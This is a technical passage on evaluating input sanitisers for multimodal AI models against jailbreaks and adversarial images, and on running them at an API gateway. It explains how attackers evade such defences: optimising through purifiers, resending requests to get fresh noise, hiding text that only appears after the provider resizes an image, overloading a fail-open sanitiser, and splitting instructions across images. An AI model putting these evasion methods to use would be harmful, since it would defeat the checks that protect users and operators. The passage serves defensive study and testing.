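The small increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker in this test knows the defence but makes little use of that knowledge. If A is the attacker's alteration and D the sanitiser, BAP looks for an alteration that works on the sanitised prompt x̂ = D(x):

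max_A log p(y\* | A(x̂)).

The target model, however, receives D(A(x̂)), because BlueSuffix sanitises the prompt again. An attacker who optimised through the whole defence would instead solve

max_A log p(y\* | D(A(x))).

In this second problem, the search tests each candidate after sanitising it, so it favours changes that survive. The search in the published test, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, does not favour such changes, so DiffPure can remove the new perturbation much as it removed the old one.

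Optimising an attack through all of BlueSuffix would be harder than optimising one through an image purifier alone. The attacker can compute gradients through a diffusion model, but the text purifier produces discrete words, so the attacker would have to search by trying many wordings. The text purifier's first step is the obvious weak point because it copies a question unchanged if it detects no risk. A fair test would include a search for harmful requests that this step fails to flag.

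The test also covers only one target model and one attack, the one the suffix generator was trained to resist. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may get past BlueSuffix.

### Optimising through an image purifier

Lin and colleagues tested image defences against the kind of attack missing from the BlueSuffix test. They used their simulated web-shop pages and a perturbation budget of 64/255. They started from the strongest attack prepared without knowledge of the defence, then improved it for 60 steps using gradients computed through the defence.

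Rounding during compression has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use that gradient to improve the attack. The usual solution is to round normally when producing the image but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a diffusion purifier, the attacker computes the gradient through every denoising step and averages it over several random noise patterns, because otherwise the attack might work for only one pattern.

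The table shows the share of attacked pages on which the model still chose the right product. The figures for an attacker who doesn't know the defence cover a wider set of prepared attacks than the 85.0% given earlier for the Divide-and-Conquer purifier.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
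| Added noise, 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their protection once the attacker knew about them. JPEG kept the right answer on only 5 of the 60 pages. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, Seip and Hein similarly found that optimising through the compression raised the attack's success rate from 21.6% to 53.3%.

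The standard Divide-and-Conquer purifier also lost 30 percentage points, but it still did better against an attacker who knew about it (57.5%) than JPEG did against one who didn't (40.0%). The 95% intervals overlap (45% to 70% and 28% to 52%), but a company choosing between the two would probably gain more from using the purifier than from keeping its use of JPEG compression secret.

More noise made the purifier much harder to attack. The stronger setting, which raises the noise level outside the most important regions from 0.2 to 0.3, increased accuracy under adaptive attack from 57.5% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by another 2.3 percentage points. The two settings performed almost equally against attackers who didn't know the defence, so a company that tested only against those attackers would have seen no reason to accept the lower accuracy on clean pages.

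The purifiers' accuracy figures under adaptive attack are upper bounds, because a longer or better search might find attacks that this one missed. Lin and colleagues checked this on 20 pages by continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed noise level of 0.2, so the original 60 steps had not been enough. For the standard Divide-and-Conquer purifier, it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. They report no such check for the stronger setting, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the three figures.

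Another test checked for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model more robust. One sign of masking is that larger perturbation budgets don't help the attacker. On ten pages, accuracy changed little between 8/255 and 24/255, but at 128/255 it fell to 30% for Divide-and-Conquer and 35% for the fixed noise level. The gradients were therefore of some use to the attacker, but ten pages are too few to rule out masking at ordinary budgets.

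The attacker again had the target model's true gradients, and also optimised each photo for the exact page it would appear on. A real seller who uploads a photo can't know which other products an agent will see beside it. A model behind a closed API might therefore keep more than 57.5% accuracy, but no one has shown how much more.

DiffCAP did much better in its developers' own adaptive test. Fu and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 8/255, again using approximate gradients averaged over the noise. LLaVA's caption score with DiffCAP was 122.2 on clean images and 114.9 under this attack. On TextVQA, the attack lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, from 25.1% to 21.7%, while DiffCAP itself had already lowered accuracy on clean images by 11.8 points.

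However, the attacks in that test may have been weak. Without any defence, LLaVA still scored 23.4% on VQAv2, a general benchmark of questions about photographs, under an ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255. In the main DiffCAP experiments, an attack with half that budget reduced the same score to zero. The larger budget should have done at least as much damage, so the search was probably less thorough. This is a good reason to check how an adaptive test's attacks affect the undefended model before relying on its results for the defence.

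### Repeated attempts

Published attack success rates usually describe one attempt per request, but an attacker whose request fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 4.65% per attempt, BAP's success rate against BlueSuffix on LLaVA, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 15 attempts and reaches about 91% after 50. At 0.47%, the rate on Gemini for images computed on LLaVA, the chance is about 21% after 50 attempts and passes 50% after 148. Even a test with no successes in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 3%, at which the chance passes 50% after 23 independent attempts.

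But attempts are often not independent. The 4.65% comes from sending 1,680 different questions, not from sending one question many times. If BlueSuffix always failed on the same 4.65% of questions and always stopped the rest, the rate after 50 attempts would still be 4.65%. The actual rate probably lies between this and the rate under full independence, since some requests are easier to get through than others.

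*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the result from a small number of attempts. It gives each harmful request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate within N attempts is then

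ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 2.05, for example, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.65%, but most requests have a much lower one. The rate after 50 attempts is then about 29%, compared with 91% under independence.

The number of requests with success rates near zero determines how slowly the total grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of language models attempting the same problem many times, proves that the average improves as a power law if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. The Beta distribution has this property. In the example, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 2^10 = 1,024 times as many attempts.

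This slower growth appears in prompt injection tests that report success over repeated attempts. These tests measure how well a model and its provider's safeguards resist instructions hidden in outside material, not how well a sanitiser stops jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's published safety documentation. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column of the table shows the rate that the independence formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

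| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-attempt attack success rate as BlueSuffix on LLaVA. The independence formula was fairly accurate for ten attempts but gave far too high a rate for a hundred, evidently because some attacks had very little chance of working however often the attacker tried. Even so, attacks succeeded in a majority of cases after a hundred attempts, although the single-attempt rate looked low.

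The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. In the graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

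Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the independence formula predicts, because attackers learn from refusals which wordings fail and from partial answers which come close. Suppose the chance of success starts at 4.65% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 62%, compared with 38% if attackers learn nothing. Switching to a different kind of attack can have the same effect, since the model may refuse a request made with one method but answer it with another.

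### Sanitisers that give different results each time

A randomised sanitiser can give a different result each time it processes the same input. DiffPure adds new random noise to every image, and the BlueSuffix generator samples a new suffix for every request. An attacker whose request fails may therefore succeed by resending it.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Suppose a purifier stops an attacked image with 80% of all possible noise patterns. If it uses fresh noise each time, an attacker who sends the image ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. If it always uses the same pattern, all ten attempts have the same result, so the chance stays at 20%.

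Reusing the same noise pattern weakens the defence, because an adaptive attacker can tune the image to it. Lucas and colleagues tested this for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, giving the attacker full access to the model and the defence. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and alternating between three matched fresh noise. They conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from removing the noise, not from the noise being unpredictable.

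The 88% figure is for an attacker who submits each finished image once. If each image had an independent 88% chance of being classified correctly on every submission, only 60% would be classified correctly four times in a row, and fresh noise would do worse than the fixed pattern by the fourth attempt. In practice, some images resist more reliably than others, so the decline would probably be slower.

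A company could use one noise pattern for all images and keep it secret. The pattern would act like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, a small secret that is easy to replace. An attacker could practise on a copy of the purifier but would have to guess the pattern, and resending the same image would not expose it to new noise. Cropping or resizing the image would still line it up differently with the noise, so the attacker would keep some of the extra chances. The target model and the language model that rewrites the text also usually generate text with some randomness, which fixing the image noise doesn't remove.

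### Limits on accounts and queries

The Nag Factor assumes that attackers can easily send many queries without risk. A company can change both conditions by limiting the number of requests and closing accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones. If each attempt has a 4.65% chance of success, an attacker whose account is closed after five independent attempts has a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten such accounts allow fifty attempts and bring the chance back to 91%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

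The company also has to notice failed attempts, and a sanitiser that only changes inputs doesn't record who is attacking. BlueSuffix could provide such a record because its text purifier already checks whether each question is risky. The target model's refusals are another sign of an attack. Both signs will sometimes flag ordinary users. If 1% of harmless requests trigger a flag, someone who sends 100 requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Closing an account after five flags in a day would affect few honest users, while an attacker would usually reach that number quickly.

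Counting flagged requests is better than calculating their share of all requests. An attacker who mixes attack prompts with ordinary requests, as the BlueSuffix threat model allows, can make that share as low as they like without sending fewer attacks.

Query limits are most useful against attackers who can only learn about a secret defence by testing it. Estimating gradients from a model's outputs takes many queries, so a daily limit can make it too slow to be worthwhile. The same limit does little against someone who prepares an attack using a copy of the defence and an open model, then sends only the finished prompt.

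They do even less when the attacker isn't the user. Someone who posts an altered product photo doesn't need an account with the company that runs a shopping agent. Every agent that visits the page submits the photo on behalf of an honest customer, and a randomised purifier processes it with fresh noise each time. If a thousand agents see a photo that gets past the purifier 1% of the time, about ten of them will be misled, even though each customer sent only one request. Closing those customers' accounts would punish the victims, so the company would have to recognise the photo and block it for everyone.

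## Running a plug-in defence in front of a commercial API

A company would normally run a sanitiser on a gateway, a server through which its applications send all their requests to the provider. The company can then change the sanitiser or switch it off without modifying the applications. But an API request can contain much more than the one image and one text used in the BlueSuffix experiments, and the gateway has to handle all of it.

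### A request through the gateway

Suppose an insurance customer uploads three photos of a damaged car and a repair estimate as a PDF, then asks whether the policy covers the damage. The gateway would:

1. record where each part of the request came from;
2. obtain the contents of every image and document;
3. resize and purify the images;
4. check or rewrite the customer's text;
5. rebuild the request in the provider's format and send it;
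6. return the answer, perhaps after an output filter has checked it.

OpenAI accepts an image as data inside the request, as a web address, or as the ID of a file uploaded earlier, and Anthropic's guide to image inputs, *Vision*, lists the same three options. If the gateway inspects the picture at a web address and then forwards the address, the provider downloads the picture again. Whoever controls that website can serve a harmless picture to the gateway and an altered one to the provider. The gateway should therefore download each picture once and send its own cleaned copy as data. It should also clean files before uploading them, so that the ID refers to the cleaned version.

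OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request, and Anthropic accepts up to 600, or 100 for models with a smaller context. Claude analyses all the images in a request together, so an attacker could spread an instruction over several images that each look harmless. A gateway that checks images one at a time would miss the instruction.

Applications usually resend earlier images with every new message. The gateway can store each cleaned image under a hash of the original file and reuse it when the same file returns. This saves time and stops an attacker from getting fresh noise by resending an identical file, although changing a single pixel produces a new hash and so fresh noise.

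Agents add tool results to their requests, such as screenshots of web pages that strangers wrote. The sanitiser has to clean these too, without shifting anything in the picture, because the model may answer with the pixel coordinates of a button to click. If the gateway resizes a screenshot, it has to convert those coordinates back to the original scale.

PDFs can hold the same content twice, as a visible page and as stored text. Google's *Media resolution* lists a token allowance for the page plus the document's "native text" at its low, medium and high settings. A gateway that purified only the page images would leave an instruction in the stored text untouched. According to *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Anthropic converts PDF pages to images on its own servers, at dimensions the customer doesn't control. The customer could instead convert the pages itself, purify the images and send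 only those, but small print might become harder to read.

An input sanitiser finishes before the model starts to answer, so it delays a streamed answer without interrupting it. An output filter is more disruptive. The commercial gateway Bifrost, for example, holds back a streamed answer until it is complete and then checks the whole text. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits 10 seconds to see the start of a 500-token answer.

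The company also has to decide what happens when the sanitiser crashes or takes too long. The gateway manual *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* distinguishes between failing open, which lets the request through, and failing closed, which rejects it. An attacker who can overload the sanitiser, for example with very large images, can switch the defence off if it fails open, or stop the service for everyone if it fails closed.

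Unsupported file types can create a similar gap even when nothing fails. A mirrored copy of the manual for another gateway, LiteLLM, describes an integration that scans PDFs and office documents but forwards images without scanning them.

### Provider, customer or intermediary

The company that builds the application, the API provider, or an intermediary that forwards requests for many companies could run a sanitiser.

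| Operator | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The pixels the model receives, its activations, traffic from many customers | The request, the answer and the model |
| Customer | Its users' accounts, the source of each file, the purpose of the task | The request and the answer |
| Intermediary | Requests from several customers, often to several providers | The request, the answer and sometimes the choice of model |

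An API provider can purify an image after all resizing, but it may not know whether the image comes from the customer's own catalogue or from an unknown seller. The customer knows the source and can purify only the seller's images.

An intermediary saves its customers the work of building a gateway, but it adds another company that can read their requests. Control may also be divided further, as when Bifrost uses Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers. Google holds the rules, while Bifrost decides when to apply them and then blocks or rewrites the request.

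Renting an open model from a host leaves some of the same uncertainty as using a closed one. Cerebras, which hosts open models, processes images at no more than 1,344×1,344 pixels for one configuration of Kimi K3, and other dedicated configurations can differ. A defence tested at one host may therefore have to work with different image sizes at another, even with the same model.

### Why the sanitiser and the model may see different pixels

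Providers shrink large images before the model processes them, and the rules differ between models. The table applies the published rules to a 3,840×2,160-pixel screenshot with default settings.

| Model | Size the model receives |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,840×2,160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048×1,152 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576×1,449 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,456×819 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | About 1,120 tokens, with no pixel size given |

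If the gateway purifies the full-size screenshot before sending it to an earlier Claude model, the provider then shrinks the image, replacing about every seven pixels with one, so the model receives an image that the sanitiser never processed.

An attacker can exploit this difference. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, copies each pixel of the small picture from one pixel of the large one. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels can hide words that are barely noticeable at full size but fill the small picture. A check for harmful text on the large picture could miss them. Methods that average neighbouring pixels make this harder, but a customer may not know which method the provider uses.

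The gateway can avoid the problem by doing the last resize itself, to a size the provider won't change. Anthropic recommends resizing before upload for a different reason, to keep coordinates accurate, and publishes code that calculates the exact size. The limits are easy to misjudge without it. A scanned A4 page of 1,075×1,520 pixels is within the 1,568-pixel side limit of the earlier Claude models, but it needs 39×55 = 2,145 tokens, which is over the 1,568-token limit, so the provider shrinks it to 924×1,307. A company can also set an option that makes the API reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. Even when the image isn't resized, Claude adds empty padding at the right and bottom edges, but this doesn't alter the picture.

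With OpenAI, the gateway should set the level of image detail explicitly. At the "original" level, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's dimensions up to 65,535 pixels per side, and the API rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels. In a GPT-5.6 example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, the API rejects a 6,000×6,000 image at "original" but shrinks it to 2,500 patches at "high". Google's guide gives token allowances instead of pixel sizes, so Gemini customers can't reproduce the resizing exactly. At best, they can test the sanitiser at several image sizes.

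Resizing before purification also saves a lot of computation on detail that the provider would discard anyway. With the overlapping 256-pixel tiles that Lin and colleagues used, the full 3,840×2,160 screenshot needs 17×10 = 170 tiles, while the 1,456×819 version needs 7×4 = 28.

One possible advantage of purifying first is that shrinking the image afterwards could smooth out some of the purifier's errors, because most shrinking methods average neighbouring pixels. A company could compare both orders on its own images, as long as the gateway still does the final shrinking.

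Anthropic warns that JPEG compression can damage an image, especially when applied repeatedly. The gateway should therefore send the cleaned image in a lossless format such as PNG if the file isn't too large. Claude's limit per encoded image is 10 MB on Anthropic's own API and 5 MB on Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several providers.

### Time, price and privacy

The number of denoising steps largely determines whether diffusion purification is fast enough to be practical. In the November 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, purifying a 960×540 web page once on Nvidia H100 GPUs took 45.57 seconds with the 200-step Divide-and-Conquer purifier and 1.05 seconds with the four-step version. A photograph from TextVQA took 63.70 and 1.41 seconds, respectively.

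Suppose a company purifies 100,000 such pages a day, and each copy occupies one GPU that the company rents for an assumed $3 an hour.

| Purifier | GPU hours per day | Cost per day | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 1,266 | $3,798 | $0.038 |
| Four steps | 29 | $88 | $0.0009 |

Under OpenAI's sizing rules, the same page counts as 612 tokens, which cost about $0.0024 at the $4 per million input tokens shown in OpenAI's calculator. The four-step purifier adds a little over a third to that price, and the 200-step version costs more than fifteen times as much as the image input. Processing several images on the GPU at once could lower the cost of both purifiers, and idle GPUs would raise it.

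The delay matters most for agents, which often need to see one page before they can open the next. Over 30 pages, the four-step purifier adds about half a minute and the 200-step version about 23 minutes. Larger screenshots take longer. If the time grows with the number of tiles, the four-step purifier needs about 2 seconds for the 1,456×819 screenshot and 12 seconds for the full-size one.

Rewriting the text requires a second language model, which charges for the tokens it reads and writes. With n_in input and n_out output tokens, at prices p_in and p_out per million, the cost of each rewrite is

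(n_in · p_in + n_out · p_out) / 1,000,000.

Rewriting a question with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $0.00135 per request, or $135 for 100,000 requests, if the template and question total 600 tokens and the rewritten question is 150 tokens. This is based on the model's price of $1 per million input tokens and an assumed price of $5 per million output tokens.

If the second model writes 100 tokens per second, the rewrite takes at least 1.5 seconds, and the BlueSuffix suffix generator can't start until the rewrite is finished. The text purifier doesn't use the image, so the gateway can purify the image at the same time. The user then waits for the slower of the two processes rather than for both in turn.

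Sending prompts to a second commercial model also affects privacy. If a hospital uses Gemini as its target model and GPT-4o for rewriting, two companies receive every patient's question. The hospital has to check how long each company keeps the data, where they process it and whether they may train on it. Anthropic, for example, states that it does not train models on uploaded images, but a promise from the target model's provider does not bind the company that rewrites the prompts.

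The hospital can avoid this by running the rewriting model, such as the Llama model from the BlueSuffix tests, on its own computers. If it prefers a commercial model, it can replace names and addresses with placeholders before the prompt leaves the gateway. The gateway also becomes sensitive, because its stored images and logs contain material that users meant only for the application.

### When the provider replaces the model

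Providers can withdraw a hosted model before a research project ends. Google had deprecated Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave it out of their test of the encoding detector. OpenAI's image guide already marks GPT-5, o3 and several smaller models for shutdown.

Replacing a model can also change how images are processed. The default detail level is equivalent to "high", which shrinks large images, for GPT-5.4, but to "original" for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If a company moves from an earlier Claude model to a current one, the same 3,840×2,160 screenshot is billed as 4,784 tokens instead of 1,560, and the model can read much smaller print. In both cases, a sanitiser tuned to the old image size would be working under new conditions, even though the company had not changed its own code.

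The same defence can have opposite effects on different models. Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to harmless prompts and then added SAGE, the instruction to check each request for harm. SAGE raised the refusal rate from 79% to 92% on Gemini 2.0 Flash but lowered it from 62% to 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Before switching models, a company should therefore repeat four measurements, with the sanitiser on and off:

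- accuracy on its own ordinary requests, including images with small print;
- refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous;
- the success rate of known attacks, with each component switched off in turn;
- the delay and the total price per request, including output tokens.

Output tokens belong on the list because a poorer image can make an answer more expensive. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola compared two detail levels for GPT-5.5 on a test with image questions. The low level reduced accuracy from 79.0% to 65.2%. It also raised the cost per question from 4.5 to 5.1 cents because the model reasoned for longer over the blurred images. Purification removes detail too, so it might have a similar effect.

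A company needs about 1,950 ordinary requests in each of two separate groups, one with the sanitiser and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as small as the one in the BlueSuffix test, from 81.6% to 78.0%, at the usual 5% significance level. If it sends the same requests both ways, and the outcome differs for 10% of them, about 600 are enough.

### What the cloud guardrail services do

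Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell services that screen requests to a model. For images, their documentation describes classifying and blocking, not cleaning.

| Service | Images | Text | Alters the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | Scans, reports and can block | Scans, reports and can block | Can mask sensitive data in text |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Classifies and blocks | Classifies and blocks | Can mask personal data in text |
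| Azure AI Content Safety | Classifies, so the application can block | Detects harmful content and prompt attacks | No alteration described for inputs |

Model Armor can screen requests to models on Google Cloud and other clouds, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Its direct API accepts text, documents and images, but Google Cloud notes that most of Model Armor's integrations with other services scan only text. The Gemini Enterprise integration also accepts documents but does not screen the images inside them. Since July 2026, customers have been able to choose text, images or both when they set up a template in Google's web console, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

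Google's documentation uses the word "sanitize" for this screening, which can mislead a buyer looking for a purifier. The changes it makes are to private information. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes how the gateway can use the service to remove identifying details from text.

Bedrock Guardrails assigns a confidence level to text and images in six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's *Create your guardrail* explains that the customer chooses how strict each filter is. The service can also find names, addresses and phone numbers in a prompt. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* describes one setting that rejects the whole request and another that replaces these details with standard labels.

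AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that customers can block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. This is the seller's own figure and an upper limit. To judge the filter, a customer would also need to know what share of harmless images it blocks at the same setting.

Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft now calls "Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane", can analyse an image together with its accompanying text in some regions. This could help with pairs that are harmful only in combination. A separate feature, Prompt Shields, looks for jailbreaks in the user's message and for hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages, then returns a detection result. Microsoft also offers error correction, which *Foundry Safety* describes for the model's answers, not the user's input.

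The Azure image filter accepts images up to 2,048×2,048 pixels and 4 MB, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. A 4,000×3,000-pixel photo must be shrunk for the filter, but GPT-6 Astra can read it at full size. Harmful text in small print could then be illegible to the filter but legible to the target model. To prevent this, the gateway would have to send the model the same shrunken image, or cut the original into pieces and have the filter check each one.

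None of the functions described above restores an adversarially perturbed image. An altered product photo shows nothing violent or hateful, so a content filter is unlikely to block it. A company that wants its agent to read such photos correctly still needs a purifier, and can use the commercial services for openly harmful material.

### A traffic example

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are BAP attacks and the rest are ordinary. If the BlueSuffix results for LLaVA hold, the defence cuts the number of successful attacks from about 61 to 5, preventing about 56. The share of ordinary requests that the model answers properly also falls by 3.6 percentage points, so the service loses about 3,600 good answers, or about 64 for each attack prevented.

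If H is the harm from one successful attack and L the loss from one spoiled answer, the defence pays for itself when

N_a · Δ · H > N_b · c · L,

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, Δ is the fall in the attack success rate and c is the clean cost. Here H has to be more than 64 times L, before the price of running the sanitiser. An agent that can transfer money probably meets this condition. A shopping assistant whose worst failure is an embarrassing answer may not, particularly if confused customers leave.

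The estimate of lost answers to harmless prompts is the least certain number in this calculation, because the BlueSuffix test used too few such prompts to distinguish 8,600 lost answers from none. The figure of 56 prevented attacks also depends on every attacker giving up after one attempt, which is more plausible if the company limits repeated requests.

A stronger target model changes the result much more. GPT-5 had an average attack success rate of 2.17% in the MMJailBench tests. At that rate, even a perfect sanitiser would prevent only about two of the 100 attacks, because the rest would fail without it. If sanitising still lowered performance on clean inputs by 3.6 points, the company would lose about 1,700 good answers for each attack prevented. MMJailBench used different attacks from BAP, but its results show why a company should measure the attack success rate on its undefended model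 before it buys or builds a defence.

Screening requests first can reduce the losses. The gateway runs a detector on every request and sanitises only those it flags. The table assumes that the detector flags 1% of ordinary requests, and compares a detector that catches every attack with one that catches 14%. This is roughly the range that Zhang and colleagues found for requests disguised as code and as formal logic.

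| What the gateway does | Successful attacks prevented | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitises every request | 56 | 3,596 |
| Sanitises flagged requests, detector catches all attacks | 56 | 36 |
| Sanitises flagged requests, detector catches 14% | 8 | 36 |
| Refuses flagged requests, detector catches all attacks | 61 | 815 |
| Refuses flagged requests, detector catches 14% | 9 | 815 |

With a perfect detector, sanitising flagged requests prevents almost as many attacks as refusing them and loses far fewer good answers. But the figure of 36 lost answers assumes that the sanitiser spoils flagged requests no more often than others. The harmless requests that a detector mistakes for attacks are also those a text purifier is most likely to rewrite as dangerous. If the target model refused all of them, 815 good answers would be lost, the same number as with outright refusal.

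Screening also saves computation, because the gateway purifies about 1,100 images instead of 100,000. With the four-step purifier, that takes about 19 minutes of GPU time instead of 29 hours. The detector still has to examine every request, so it has to be much faster than the sanitiser and use much less computation.

A text-only detector can't find a perturbation in an image. The gateway can instead choose which images to purify by source, treating photos from strangers and leaving the company's own catalogue untouched. If 5% of ordinary requests contained an outside image, and purification spoiled the same share of answers to the clean requests it processed, this rule would spoil about 180 answers instead of 3,600. It wouldn't protect against an altered photo already in the catalogue, so the company would need to purify or check suppliers' pictures on arrival.
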